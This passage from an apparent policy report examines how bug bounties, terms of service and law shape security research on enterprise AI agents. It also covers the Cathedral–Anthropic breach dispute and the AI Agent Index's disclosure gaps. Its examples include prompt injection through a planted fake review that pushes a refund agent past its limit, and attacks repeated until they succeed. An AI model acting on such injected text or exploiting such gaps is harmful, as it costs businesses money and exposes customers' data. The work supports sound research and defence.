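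The exclusion of user-created agents matters even more. If the retailer built its refund agent on Microsoft's platform and wrote careless instructions, a report about the resulting problem would fall outside the Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty, though a flaw in the platform itself could still qualify. This exclusion is reasonable, since Microsoft can't rewrite its customers' instructions. But the retailer is unlikely to have its own programme, and the company that trained the model may well class the problem as a jailbreak and exclude it too. As a result, there may be no programme that covers the agent as the retailer configured it, which research also tends to miss.

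Some business vendors are less restrictive. Glean, which sells AI search for company documents, lists theft of data through language models as in scope, and Atlassian publishes guidance for people who test its AI features. Adobe has added a tier that pays up to $15,000 for critical flaws in its AI features. These programmes reward work on the vendor's layer of an enterprise product, which helps every customer on the platform, but that work doesn't show whether a particular customer's own settings are safe.

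The eight products 0DIN covers are coding tools, browsers and assistants, most of which an individual can sign up for. An intermediary could in principle accept reports that vendors exclude, and 0DIN does accept jailbreaks. But it depends on researchers who have access to the product, so it has the same difficulty with private agents as everyone else.

### Whether the reasons for exclusion hold up

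Piao and colleagues also recorded why vendors exclude AI flaws. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five said the flaw could not be reproduced reliably. Four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not fix the problem.

The argument about impact is often that a jailbreak affects only the attacker's own session. This is convincing when someone coaxes a chatbot into swearing, but much less so when the answer helps that person hurt someone else. AI companies evidently know this. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but runs private campaigns on biological risks. In 2024, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for "universal" jailbreaks that could get answers on high-risk subjects such as chemical and biological weapons.

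The argument also applies poorly to agents that act for a business. In the retailer's case, the attacker may be the only user in the conversation, and the victim is the shop that pays the refund. A sensible reviewer would probably count the shop's loss as harm to someone else, but a researcher who reads "users other than the attacker" literally might not report it.

Reproducibility is a more reasonable demand, because language models vary their answers and a vendor can't investigate every odd reply. OpenAI's threshold for hijacked agents is 50%. The hypothetical refund attack from earlier, which worked in 40 of 100 attempts, would fall short. Yet an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

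$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.4, three attempts give a 78% chance of a refund. Even an attack that works 5% of the time is more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts. Real attempts may not be independent, since a filter that stops one message will often stop the next, and a human may notice the repetition. But a threshold of 50% per attempt is a rule for managing a vendor's workload, and it doesn't separate dangerous attacks from harmless ones.

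A low threshold would have drawbacks too, because vendors would have to sort through many more reports, a lot of them noise. A compromise might be to accept less reliable attacks if the researcher shows that repeating the attack takes little effort and that one success does serious damage.

The claim that a flaw can't be fixed is the most troubling for customers. OpenAI argued that problems in a model "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google said that it may be infeasible to prevent jailbreaks completely. These are sound reasons not to pay for each new jailbreak, because a vendor could pay for thousands without making the model much safer. But if a weakness is permanent, the people who build on the model need to know more about it. The retailer can't retrain the model, but it can lower the £50 limit or pass more refund requests to staff. Anthropic's safeguards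 bounty is also some evidence that reports are still useful, since the company pays for ways past its filters to improve them.

Hallucinations are the strongest case for exclusion. If an agent invents a returns policy, the retailer may lose money, but there is no attacker, and one example is little evidence of how often the agent makes such errors. The vendor would learn more by measuring the error rate on a large set of real questions, because bounties are good at finding single serious failures but bad at estimating how common ordinary ones are.

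### How exclusions affect the public record

A flaw becomes public knowledge only if someone looks for it, finds it, reports it and is free to publish. Differences at each step multiply. Suppose two flaws are equally common and equally easy to find, but only one is in scope. Researchers look for the in-scope flaw in 30% of products and report it 90% of the time. They look for the other in 10% of products and report it 40% of the time. If half of all reports become public, the in-scope flaw would appear in the public record for 13.5% of products and the other for 2%, a nearly sevenfold difference unrelated to risk.

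Known problems can also disappear from the record. Microsoft usually doesn't pay for flaws already known to the security community, or for types of flaw where it is working on a broad fix. This is sensible because it avoids paying repeatedly for the same information. But payments for a weakness may then drop while the weakness is still widespread, and someone who counts paid reports could mistake the drop for an improvement.

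Someone who reads only bounty reports will also overestimate how serious the average flaw is. Vendors ask for proof of harm, so the flaws that qualify are more serious than the typical one.

Outsiders can learn even less about private programmes. Piao and colleagues found ten vendors that show their scope only to invited researchers, so they could not study what those vendors accept. Anthropic said that it limited its 2025 programme to invited researchers so that it could respond quickly, and there are obvious reasons not to publish working attacks that involve dangerous subjects. But outsiders cannot see some of the most careful testing of safeguards unless the company reports on it. A lack of published jailbreaks for a new filter could mean that the filter works, or that people broke it in private.

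This applies mainly to evidence from vulnerability programmes. Academic researchers don't generally need a bounty, and they studied model theft for years before any vendor put it in scope. Programme scope is therefore a good explanation for a shortage of vendor advisories about a type of flaw, but a weaker one for a shortage of papers.

"Out of scope" often means only that the vendor won't pay for a report, but researchers may also hold back because they think it means "forbidden". Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty but, in the same policy, asks people to report them by email with enough detail to reproduce them. Microsoft accepts reports of harmful content through its ordinary portal, under the label "AI derived harm". Neither company would invite these reports if it objected to all such testing.

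Actual prohibitions usually concern conduct, such as disrupting a service or opening other customers' data, and they apply even when the product is in scope. Tripadvisor lists attacks on its AI systems as "ineligible", which means it won't pay for reports of them but leaves it unclear whether researchers may try them. A researcher would be wise to ask the vendor in writing first, particularly because a safe harbor (a promise not to take action against good-faith research) may cover only what is in scope.

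### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

Even a tester who works through a programme can end up in an argument about its rules. In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded that year by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. The agents used third-party software and took less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the startup had not reached customers' conversations with Claude or the model's weights.

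Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, writes that the test took place under Anthropic's authorised disclosure programme. But Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty's rules and of not disclosing everything it had done, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral replied that it had minimised its access to data, in line with good research practice.

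None of these reports identifies the rule Cathedral is supposed to have broken, so an outsider can't settle the matter. Anthropic generally presumes good faith in people who follow the rules, but its policy gives it "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher acted in good faith. This means the company that suffered the intrusion also judges it. Anthropic may be right, and its logs are probably the best evidence of what the agents did, but nobody independent appears to have compared them with Cathedral's.

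The finding doesn't depend on which side is right. Anthropic confirmed the access and closed the route. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read a draft of Cathedral's report for the *Washington Post* and thought the problem was significant. He said that outside software connected to a company's systems is difficult for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

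The speed of the hack is less certain. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the business tools. If so, "under 12 hours" may describe only the route that worked, and any assessment of how well Anthropic's defences held up would need to count the days of failed attempts too.

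Cathedral's agents did not have to defeat Claude, so the result provides very little information about the model under the retailer's agent. It is more relevant to the software around that agent, which also connects to order records and perhaps to email that other companies host. A vendor can invite people to test its own systems, but it can't normally give permission on behalf of its suppliers. OpenAI explicitly requires people testing agents that connect to outside tools to also respect the terms of the companies that run those tools. To test the retailer's refund agent from end to end, a researcher might need permission from the retailer, the platform vendor and every company whose software the agent can reach.

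## Checking what contracts and the law allow

A researcher who wants to test the shoe retailer's refund agent accepts a contract if she opens an account with an AI company, but the law on computer access applies to her either way. What she may do depends on whether she is an outsider using the chat window on the shop's website, an employee of the retailer (a paying customer of the AI company), or a tester the retailer has hired under a confidentiality agreement.

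### From opening an account to publishing

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one contract for individuals and another for businesses. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover people who use ChatGPT and similar products, except in most of Europe, which has a separate version. Businesses and developers accept a services agreement. The business clauses in the table come from the May 2025 version of that agreement. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a newer version in force since January 2026, so customers should check the wording of their own contract.

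Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Commercial Terms of Service* divide users in the same way. ConductAtlas dates the commercial terms to June 2025. The *Usage Policy* applies in addition to both contracts. Its current version took effect on 12 November 2026, and the *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

| Stage | Restriction | Terms | Who it binds |
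|---|---|---|---|
| Account | No use of the service to build a competing product, and no help for others who try | Anthropic, commercial, June 2025 | Customers |
| Testing | No bypassing of safety measures | OpenAI, individuals, January 2026; OpenAI, business, May 2025 | Outsiders with a personal account; customers, who must not let their users do it either |
| Testing | No jailbreaking or prompt injection without Anthropic's permission | Anthropic, Usage Policy, November 2026 | Outsiders, customers and hired testers |
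| Testing | No reverse engineering | All four contracts | Outsiders with a personal account; customers |
| Testing | No automated use without an API key, unless Anthropic explicitly permits it | Anthropic, consumer, October 2025 | Outsiders with a personal account |
| Keeping the account | No return through another account after a ban | Anthropic, Usage Policy, November 2026 | Outsiders, customers and hired testers |
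| Publishing | No conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to harm, including to its reputation | Anthropic, consumer, October 2025 | Outsiders with a personal account |
| Publishing | Security audit reports stay confidential; no public statement about the business relationship without permission | OpenAI, business, May 2025 | Customers, and hired testers who receive the reports |

Most people can easily open a Claude account, although Anthropic doesn't serve every country and can ask business customers to prove who they are and how they use Claude. Its rule on competing products limits what customers build with Claude, so a rival company's safety team could probably still test the model and publish the results. The team would have less freedom to reuse Claude's answers, because Anthropic bans training any AI model on them without permission. OpenAI's similar ban covers only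 models that compete with its own.

The ban on bypassing safeguards affects safety research most directly. Anthropic applies it to everyone who sends text to its models, even through another company's product. If the retailer's agent runs on Claude, a shopper who tries to jailbreak it through the chat window breaks a policy she has probably never seen. Anthropic might find it hard to enforce the policy against her, but it can suspend the retailer's access if it reasonably believes one of the retailer's users is breaking the rules. An outsider's test could therefore shut down the agent for every customer. Under its own agreement, OpenAI can ask the retailer to suspend the individual user, though it can also suspend a business that itself breaks the agreement.

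The retailer needs to be careful even when it tests its own agent. OpenAI's list of restrictions has no exception for a customer who bypasses safety measures as a test. Anthropic allows security research on systems that the user owns or operates, but only as an exception to its rules on breaking into computers and networks. A different part of its policy bans jailbreaking and prompt injection without Anthropic's prior permission. The retailer might plant a fake product review to see whether the agent will ignore the £50 limit. The limit is the retailer's own, and few people would call a refund a harmful output, but the fake review is a prompt injection, which Anthropic explicitly gives as an example of what it forbids. The retailer should ask Anthropic for permission in writing, and any tester it hires should see the answer before starting.

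The rule on automated use may influence which layer researchers measure. Someone who wants to run the same attack 100 times on the Claude app can't use a script without permission, so she will probably use the API instead and test the model without some of the app's protections. Reverse-engineering clauses could also limit attempts to identify the parts of a product. OpenAI forbids individuals to try to discover the "underlying components" of its services, which might cover some of the probing a researcher would do to work out which model is answering.

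A business that breaks the rules also risks a claim for damages, as well as losing its account. OpenAI's agreement normally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer that breaches the restrictions loses that protection. Its total liability is usually capped at what it paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months. The cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, and it's unclear whether an arbitrator would put a deliberate jailbreak test in that category. A small retailer might reasonably decide not to run the test because of this legal uncertainty.

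Neither company's list of business restrictions bans publishing benchmark results. Some enterprise software contracts do, through a "DeWitt clause", named after a database researcher whose results displeased Oracle. The retailer should check its contract with the platform vendor for such a clause, and for any rule that limits tests to the retailer's own area of the service (its "tenant") or bars competitors.

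Anthropic's clause on reputational harm could, read literally, cover any unflattering paper by someone with a personal account. But its disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and asks them to coordinate the timing, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. A hired tester has the client's permission to test but usually has no right to publish without the client's consent, while an outsider is freer to publish but has much less permission to test. Some of the best evidence about enterprise agents is therefore likely to be in consultants' reports that only their clients can read.

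### Suspensions and deterred research at seven developers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic account of how such terms affect research. It compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. All seven restricted what users could do with their models, and none had a legal safe harbor that clearly covered research on a model's behaviour as well as on ordinary security. Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained in much detail how they enforced their rules. Google and Inflection gave users some justification when they blocked a request, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney offered an appeal.

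Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many cases there were or what provoked them. In the case they describe, an artist investigated whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees. Midjourney's terms said that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

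The evidence that research was deterred is weaker because it comes from informal conversations among the co-authors and their colleagues. Some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting, and some shared sensitive findings only with people they knew. Researchers also had an incentive to choose milder tests, such as testing text instead of images or tool use. If that incentive is common, it would help explain why so few papers study agents' actions, though convenience also explains much of this.

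Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out researchers who gave up or never had access. Those researchers matter most to a study of deterrence, and without them the paper probably misses some abandoned projects. On the other hand, people who campaign for better access may have had worse experiences than most. The paper is good evidence that suspensions happened and that researchers feared them, but it can't show how much research was prevented as a result.

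They also found that most of the testing they knew of focused on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama. Researchers can run Llama on their own computers without an account, so account rules may be one reason that research disproportionately studies open models. But open models still carry some contractual risk. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual-property litigation.

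### Bans, deterrents and clauses nobody enforces

Many researchers evidently do what the terms forbid. Longpre and colleagues cite many published jailbreaks and describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. In the earlier count of papers on agent security, 190 of 274 tested GPT models, which also suggests that OpenAI's terms haven't kept researchers away, although many of those papers had no need to bypass a safeguard. The ban on bypassing safeguards seems to go mostly unenforced for academic tests of well-known models.

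Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that this is too optimistic. They think much of the published work comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies, while thousands of less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. This is plausible, but they give no count. Someone could test it by comparing the researchers who publish on closed models with those who publish on open ones.

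Even lax enforcement can deter people who depend on their accounts. Suppose each project that involves jailbreaks carries a 2% chance of suspension. If these risks are independent, a laboratory that runs 20 such projects has a 33% chance of at least one suspension, which could interrupt all other work on the same account. A student who runs one project faces only a 2% chance, but might lose access halfway through a thesis. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that failing to enforce a rule doesn't waive their right to enforce it later, so a researcher can't treat past tolerance as permission.

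Other restrictions do prevent research. Customers can ask OpenAI for its security audit reports but can't publish them, and outsiders can't ask for them. Anthropic's rules bar a banned researcher from returning under a new account. An outsider also needs the retailer's permission to test its live agent with other shoppers' data, however permissive the AI company's rules are.

To judge which of these situations applies, the retailer can look for tests that others have published on the same product under the same terms. If there are dozens, the contract probably isn't the reason a particular flaw is missing from the literature. If there are none, the retailer can't tell whether the contract, a lack of access or a lack of interest kept researchers away. In practice, contracts are a poor explanation for missing research on GPT or Claude as models, but a much better one for missing research on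 the agents that businesses build with them.

### Computer-crime and copyright law

Breaking a contract isn't automatically a crime, but two American laws worry researchers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers access to a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. How it applies to someone who uses prompts to get past a model's safeguards is complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and an AI company might argue that its safeguards are such measures.

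Longpre and colleagues report no lawsuit by an AI company against a safety researcher. Their closest example comes from the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The newspaper was a well-funded opponent already in a dispute with OpenAI, but a university's lawyers might still find the argument alarming.

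In May 2022, the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. The researcher must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. The department added that some breaches of terms of service, such as using a false name on a social network, would not by themselves justify federal charges.

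The refund attack fits this definition fairly well if the researcher runs it in her own trial account. If she takes money from a real shop, she may face a fraud complaint, whatever the AI company's terms allow. A study of whether the agent treats customers with foreign names worse probably doesn't fit, because bias isn't a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI. The policy also doesn't prevent a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it without changing the law.

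Researchers also tried to reduce the copyright risk. The US Copyright Office reviews exemptions from Section 1201 every three years, and security researchers had already won one. For the 2024 round, a petitioner asked for an exemption that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. Klyman and colleagues, the Justice Department's computer-crime section, and Senator Mark Warner supported an exemption for research on safety and trustworthiness.

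In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused the exemption from Section 1201 on the Copyright Office's recommendation. The office concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. This reasoning is broadly consistent with the evidence, since the documented harms are mostly lost accounts. Klyman and colleagues had themselves warned that an exemption wouldn't be enough, because researchers could still face claims under the CFAA. The next round of exemption decisions is due in 2027.

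### Promises not to sue or suspend

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which a company would agree not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive the parts of its terms that forbid the research. The company could not be the only judge of good faith. The researchers would have to avoid harming users, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

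A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. Without it, a researcher might be safe from a lawsuit but still lose the account she needs to finish her work. A company could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who gets access, as the University of Michigan has done for research on Meta's social media data. It could also let researchers register a project in advance. If the company's monitoring then flagged an account, staff could compare its activity with the registered plan, and an independent reviewer could hear an appeal.

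More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting these ideas in March 2024. OpenAI had already responded to a draft of the paper by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Several co-authors welcomed the change in a summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but found it unclear which activities it protected. They also praised Cohere for allowing deliberate attacks on its API if researchers disclosed what they found, though Cohere made no explicit legal promise.

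Anthropic has since moved in this direction. Its consumer terms now direct people to an appeals process, which Longpre and colleagues didn't find in 2024. People can also apply for adjusted access if its safeguards interfere with their legitimate work in cybersecurity or the life sciences. But Anthropic decides who qualifies, so these schemes lack the independent review that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Anthropic's newest rules ban needless cruelty towards its models but exempt model research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). A similar exception to the jailbreaking rule would matter far more to safety researchers.

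On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. It covers tests of how a model behaves, including tests for unintended outputs and ways around safety measures. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith research as authorised, take no legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from the company's terms. The company also agrees to support a researcher if someone else brings a claim over the authorised work.

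HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards. These rules would help in disputes like the one between Cathedral and Anthropic. HackerOne doesn't list protection from account suspension among the main commitments, so the new standard seems to cover the legal half of the 2024 proposal better than the technical half.

Each company has to opt in to HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research, while the older one for traditional security research is on by default in new programmes. When HackerOne announced the AI standard, it named Anthropic, Uber and Goldman Sachs among its customers but didn't identify any of them as adopters. To find out whether a programme has adopted the standard, a researcher has to look for a badge on the programme's page.

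Adopting the safe harbor also doesn't change a programme's scope, and the safe harbor covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. It can't bind a prosecutor or the adopter's suppliers, so a researcher with the retailer's permission would still need to check the terms of the other companies behind the agent.

### The companies' reasons, and the replies

Companies' most serious worry is that people will disguise misuse as research. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts in a month for attempted jailbreaks, and 100 of them belong to researchers. If it spared everyone who claimed to be doing research, attackers would soon make the same claim. Advance registration would make this problem much easier to manage, because staff would need to look closely only at flagged accounts that match a registered project. Registration would favour people at recognised institutions, though, and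 independent researchers might find protection no easier to get than before.

Klyman and colleagues go further and argue that safety testing creates no additional risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. This claim is too strong, because a less skilled attacker could benefit from a published jailbreak that a capable government may not need, particularly before the company has fixed the problem. Delaying publication reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Longpre and colleagues are more cautious and call for empirical work on whether the benefits of wider testing outweigh the misuse. Their stronger reply is that the current rules discourage honest researchers more than criminals, who have little reason to respect a contract.

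Protecting customer data is a good reason to restrict tests on live enterprise agents. Under the proposed rules, a researcher who comes across someone else's data must stop, report it and delete her copies. That works reasonably well for accidents, but a successful attack on the retailer's agent could expose a shopper's address before the researcher could stop. The retailer could instead give her a copy of the agent with invented orders. The data would be less realistic, but the instructions, permissions and refund limit could match the live system's, so the copy would be much closer to real use than an agent she builds herself.

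Companies also have to keep their services running. A few hundred messages are unlikely to strain a large AI company's systems, but automated attack tools can send far more, and that traffic can slow down a business's agent even when the purpose is research. Rate limits address this problem directly, so it is a weak justification for banning jailbreaks themselves. Cohere's decision to permit attacks on its API suggests that at least one developer thought it could handle the traffic. Other companies may have more to lose, and their lawyers have little reason to offer similar permission voluntarily. Several companies told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until a government compelled them to.

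## Reading what developers disclose about agents in use

An outsider who can't get permission to test an agent can still read what its developer publishes. Staufer and colleagues did this systematically for the 2025 AI Agent Index, which describes 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The shoe retailer can use it to see which product layers vendors write about and which they leave out.

### How the Index works

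The team used AI models with web search to find 95 candidate agents, then checked them against existing lists. It kept 30: 12 chat applications that can use tools (such as ChatGPT and Claude Code), 5 agents that operate a browser or device (such as Perplexity's Comet), and 13 enterprise platforms (such as Salesforce's Agentforce). Seven annotators filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. Each annotator took certain fields for all 30 agents, so the same person judged every vendor's account of its guardrails, for example. A second person reviewed each entry.

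The annotators used only public information, such as documentation, websites and demos. They opened accounts where they could, but ran no tests. The Index therefore measures disclosure, not safety, and an agent with every field filled in might still pay refunds to people who aren't owed them. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but Staufer and colleagues received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

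The annotators wrote "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. The difference matters to the retailer because a vendor may have tested its agent thoroughly without publishing anything.

A vendor's silence is stronger evidence that it did no testing when vendors that test usually publish their results. Suppose that 50 of 100 vendors have tested their agents against prompt injection, and 30% of those publish the results. Fifteen vendors publish and 85 are silent, but 35 of the silent ones have done the tests, so silence lowers the chance that a given vendor tested its agent only from 50% to 41%. If 90% of the vendors that test published, the chance would fall to 9%. Enterprise vendors publish few test results of this kind, so "None found" is probably weak evidence that they did no testing.

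### Where the safety information is missing

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover guardrails, containment (running an agent in a closed-off environment), the risks the developer evaluated, internal safety results, third-party testing, benchmark results, bug bounties and known incidents. Across the 13 enterprise platforms, 69 of the 104 safety fields were empty. The last column gives earlier figures from *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a summary the University of Cambridge published in February 2026.

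| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields | Empty | Share empty | Share in February summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 104 | 69 | 66% | 63% |
| Browser | 5 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 64% |
| Chat | 12 | 96 | 42 | 44% | 43% |
| All | 30 | 240 | 135 | 56% | not given |

The Index has 227 empty fields. If 135 of those are safety fields, only 92 of the 1,110 other fields (8%) are empty, so developers are much more willing to describe what an agent does than how they checked it.

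The order of enterprise and browser agents is not reliable, because it reversed between the two versions and three more empty fields would put browser agents back on top. The gap between enterprise and chat agents is larger, but it may depend more on who makes the products than on who uses them. Seven of the 12 chat products come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which publish far more about safety than most companies. Two others, from Moonshot AI and Manus, had seven of their eight safety fields empty. Google and OpenAI also have enterprise platforms in the Index, so comparing each company's chat and enterprise entries could separate the two explanations.

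A field may also be empty because there was nothing to report. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported concerns for eight agents, and some of the other 22 may have had none.

Only four of the 30 agents had an agent-specific system card (a developer's report on tests and known risks): ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. None of these is an enterprise platform. For 25 agents, the developer disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information on third-party testing. Staufer and colleagues found third-party testing documented for three: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex.

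These small numbers depend on what counts as a test of the agent. Staufer and colleagues list an outside red-teaming benchmark in their sample entry for Claude Code, which isn't among the three agents counted as having third-party testing. That entry relies on the system card for the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5, because the card has a section on misuse of agents. One of their case studies credits only two products with a dedicated card, rather than four. A stricter reader would count fewer system cards, and a more generous one would count four agents with third-party testing. Neither would change the findings for enterprise platforms.

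For most of the products, outsiders also can't make up for the missing documents by reading the code, because 23 of the 30 are fully closed at the product level. The other seven, including the enterprise platforms n8n and Writer, publish the code of their agent framework, which a researcher could inspect without permission.

### Which agents the Index leaves out

The retailer's refund agent could not appear in the Index. Staufer and colleagues required an agent to be a public product, which excludes systems that companies use only internally. The agent also had to work with little configuration and no software engineering, and it had to be general-purpose, so they left out agents built only for legal analysis or only for coding. Their entry for a platform such as Agentforce describes the most capable agent a customer could readily set up, which may be quite different from the retailer's.

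Agents also had to meet at least one test of importance. A product qualified if it had at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or if the developer belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. Many small vendors would fail all of these tests. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that search counts favour consumer products, though the valuation rule also lets large enterprise vendors qualify.

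Search tools are also less likely to suggest agents that have little written about them online, so information about enterprise agents in general is probably even scarcer than it appears in the Index. Small open-source projects may be an exception, because anyone can read their code.

### Autonomy after deployment

The Index grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user can only watch. Enterprise platforms are at levels 1 to 2 while a customer designs an agent, because the customer chooses the triggers, actions and guardrails. Once deployed, the agents often run at levels 3 to 5. Staufer and colleagues describe agents on six platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and IBM watsonx, that start when an email arrives or a record changes and finish without human involvement.

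This can be true even though, in the survey by Pan and colleagues, most agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Staufer and colleagues recorded what a platform permits at its most capable, while Pan and colleagues asked what teams actually do. The retailer should treat the Index's level as a maximum and check its own settings to see how close the refund agent comes to it.

Enterprise agents tend to have a narrower range of actions than browser agents. Eight of the 13 platforms work mainly through connections to customer-management software, where the agent updates records. For seven platforms, the developers describe guardrails that customers can add but no containment. On some platforms, a customer can stop an agent only by stopping all agents at once or withdrawing the deployment. Four developers, including HubSpot, IBM and n8n, document no way to stop an agent while it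 runs.

Staufer and colleagues suggest that HubSpot's focus on internal databases creates a natural sandbox that limits harm to the outside world. That is true of an agent that tidies sales records, but it is less reassuring for the retailer, because a wrongly approved refund changes the retailer's own records.

### What a security certificate attests

Security certificates are much easier to find than tests of agents. Staufer and colleagues found documented compliance standards for 25 of the 30 agents, and four of the other five were Chinese products whose paperwork may not be public. The most familiar document is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

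SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls are suitably designed on one date. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), for example, covers the AI evaluator's testing platform as of 1 August 2025. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also assesses whether the controls worked over a period. Discourse's *CDCK 2026 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2026), on the company behind the Discourse forum software, covers a year. The auditor's opinion in that report is about "reasonable assurance" that the company achieved its own service commitments and system requirements. A company that never promised its agent would resist prompt injection can therefore get a clean report even if no one tested the agent against it.

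The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorised, is probably the most relevant to an agent's behaviour. The public summary of the audit of Agentforce, listed on Salesforce's *SOC 3 Report* (2026), covers only security, availability and confidentiality. HubSpot's SOC 2 report covers the same three.

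For the retailer, a certificate is useful evidence that, for example, the vendor removes former employees' access and has a process for dealing with incidents. But every control may work and the service agent could still read out another customer's address when a shopper asks about "my order". This could happen even if the agent had permission to look up both orders, the connection was encrypted and the logs were complete.

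Singapore AISI (2026), a government AI safety institute, tested agents for this kind of leak in a joint exercise with its South Korean counterpart. It recommends testing capability and safety separately. It also points out that agents may have access to more data than a task needs, and that the tools they call return text in formats that may not have appeared in the model's training data. An auditor who examines access rules would have no particular reason to discover either problem.

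Enterprise vendors probably rely on certificates because corporate buyers already ask for them, auditors know how to produce them, and one report serves every customer. No test of agent behaviour is as widely accepted. Vendors also don't know what instructions and permissions each customer will choose, so they may worry that published test results would mislead people whose agents are set up differently. A bad result could also lose sales, whereas few buyers will reject a vendor for not publishing a test that its competitors don't publish either.

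### The case of HubSpot's Breeze

HubSpot sells software for marketing, sales and customer service, and its Breeze range includes a Customer Agent that answers support requests. Businesses build Breeze agents by filling in templates. By default, the agents need approval for their actions, but those that start automatically can work in the background without it.

HubSpot publishes a lot about security. Its *Trust Center* offers a SOC 2 Type II report, and the 2025 edition covered Breeze and every other feature generally available by 30 April 2025. HubSpot also offers a summary of a 2025 penetration test, in which outside experts attacked the web application, including the language models behind its AI features. According to HubSpot, the summary gives the scope, methods, main findings and fixes.

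Staufer and colleagues nevertheless recorded no methodology or results for Breeze's penetration testing. The summary may contain little about the agents, or the annotators may not have had access to it. Some of the Trust Center's documents, including the SOC 2 report, are available only to customers and to people who accept a confidentiality agreement. If the retailer used HubSpot, it could read material marked "None found" in the Index. A researcher who accepted the agreement could read it too, but might not be free to quote it.

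The public "model cards" are much less informative. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* gives a short description of each agent and names three frameworks, one from the US standards agency NIST and two from OWASP, a software security non-profit, but it includes no test results. HubSpot's *Content Generation* gives more detail and names two controls for the Customer Agent: the model's provider retains no data, and third parties don't train models on customers' data. Both are useful, but HubSpot links them to item 3 on OWASP's list of ten risks for language models, not to item 1, which is prompt injection. Another agent on the same page has the description "Description of the new feature", which is presumably a placeholder.

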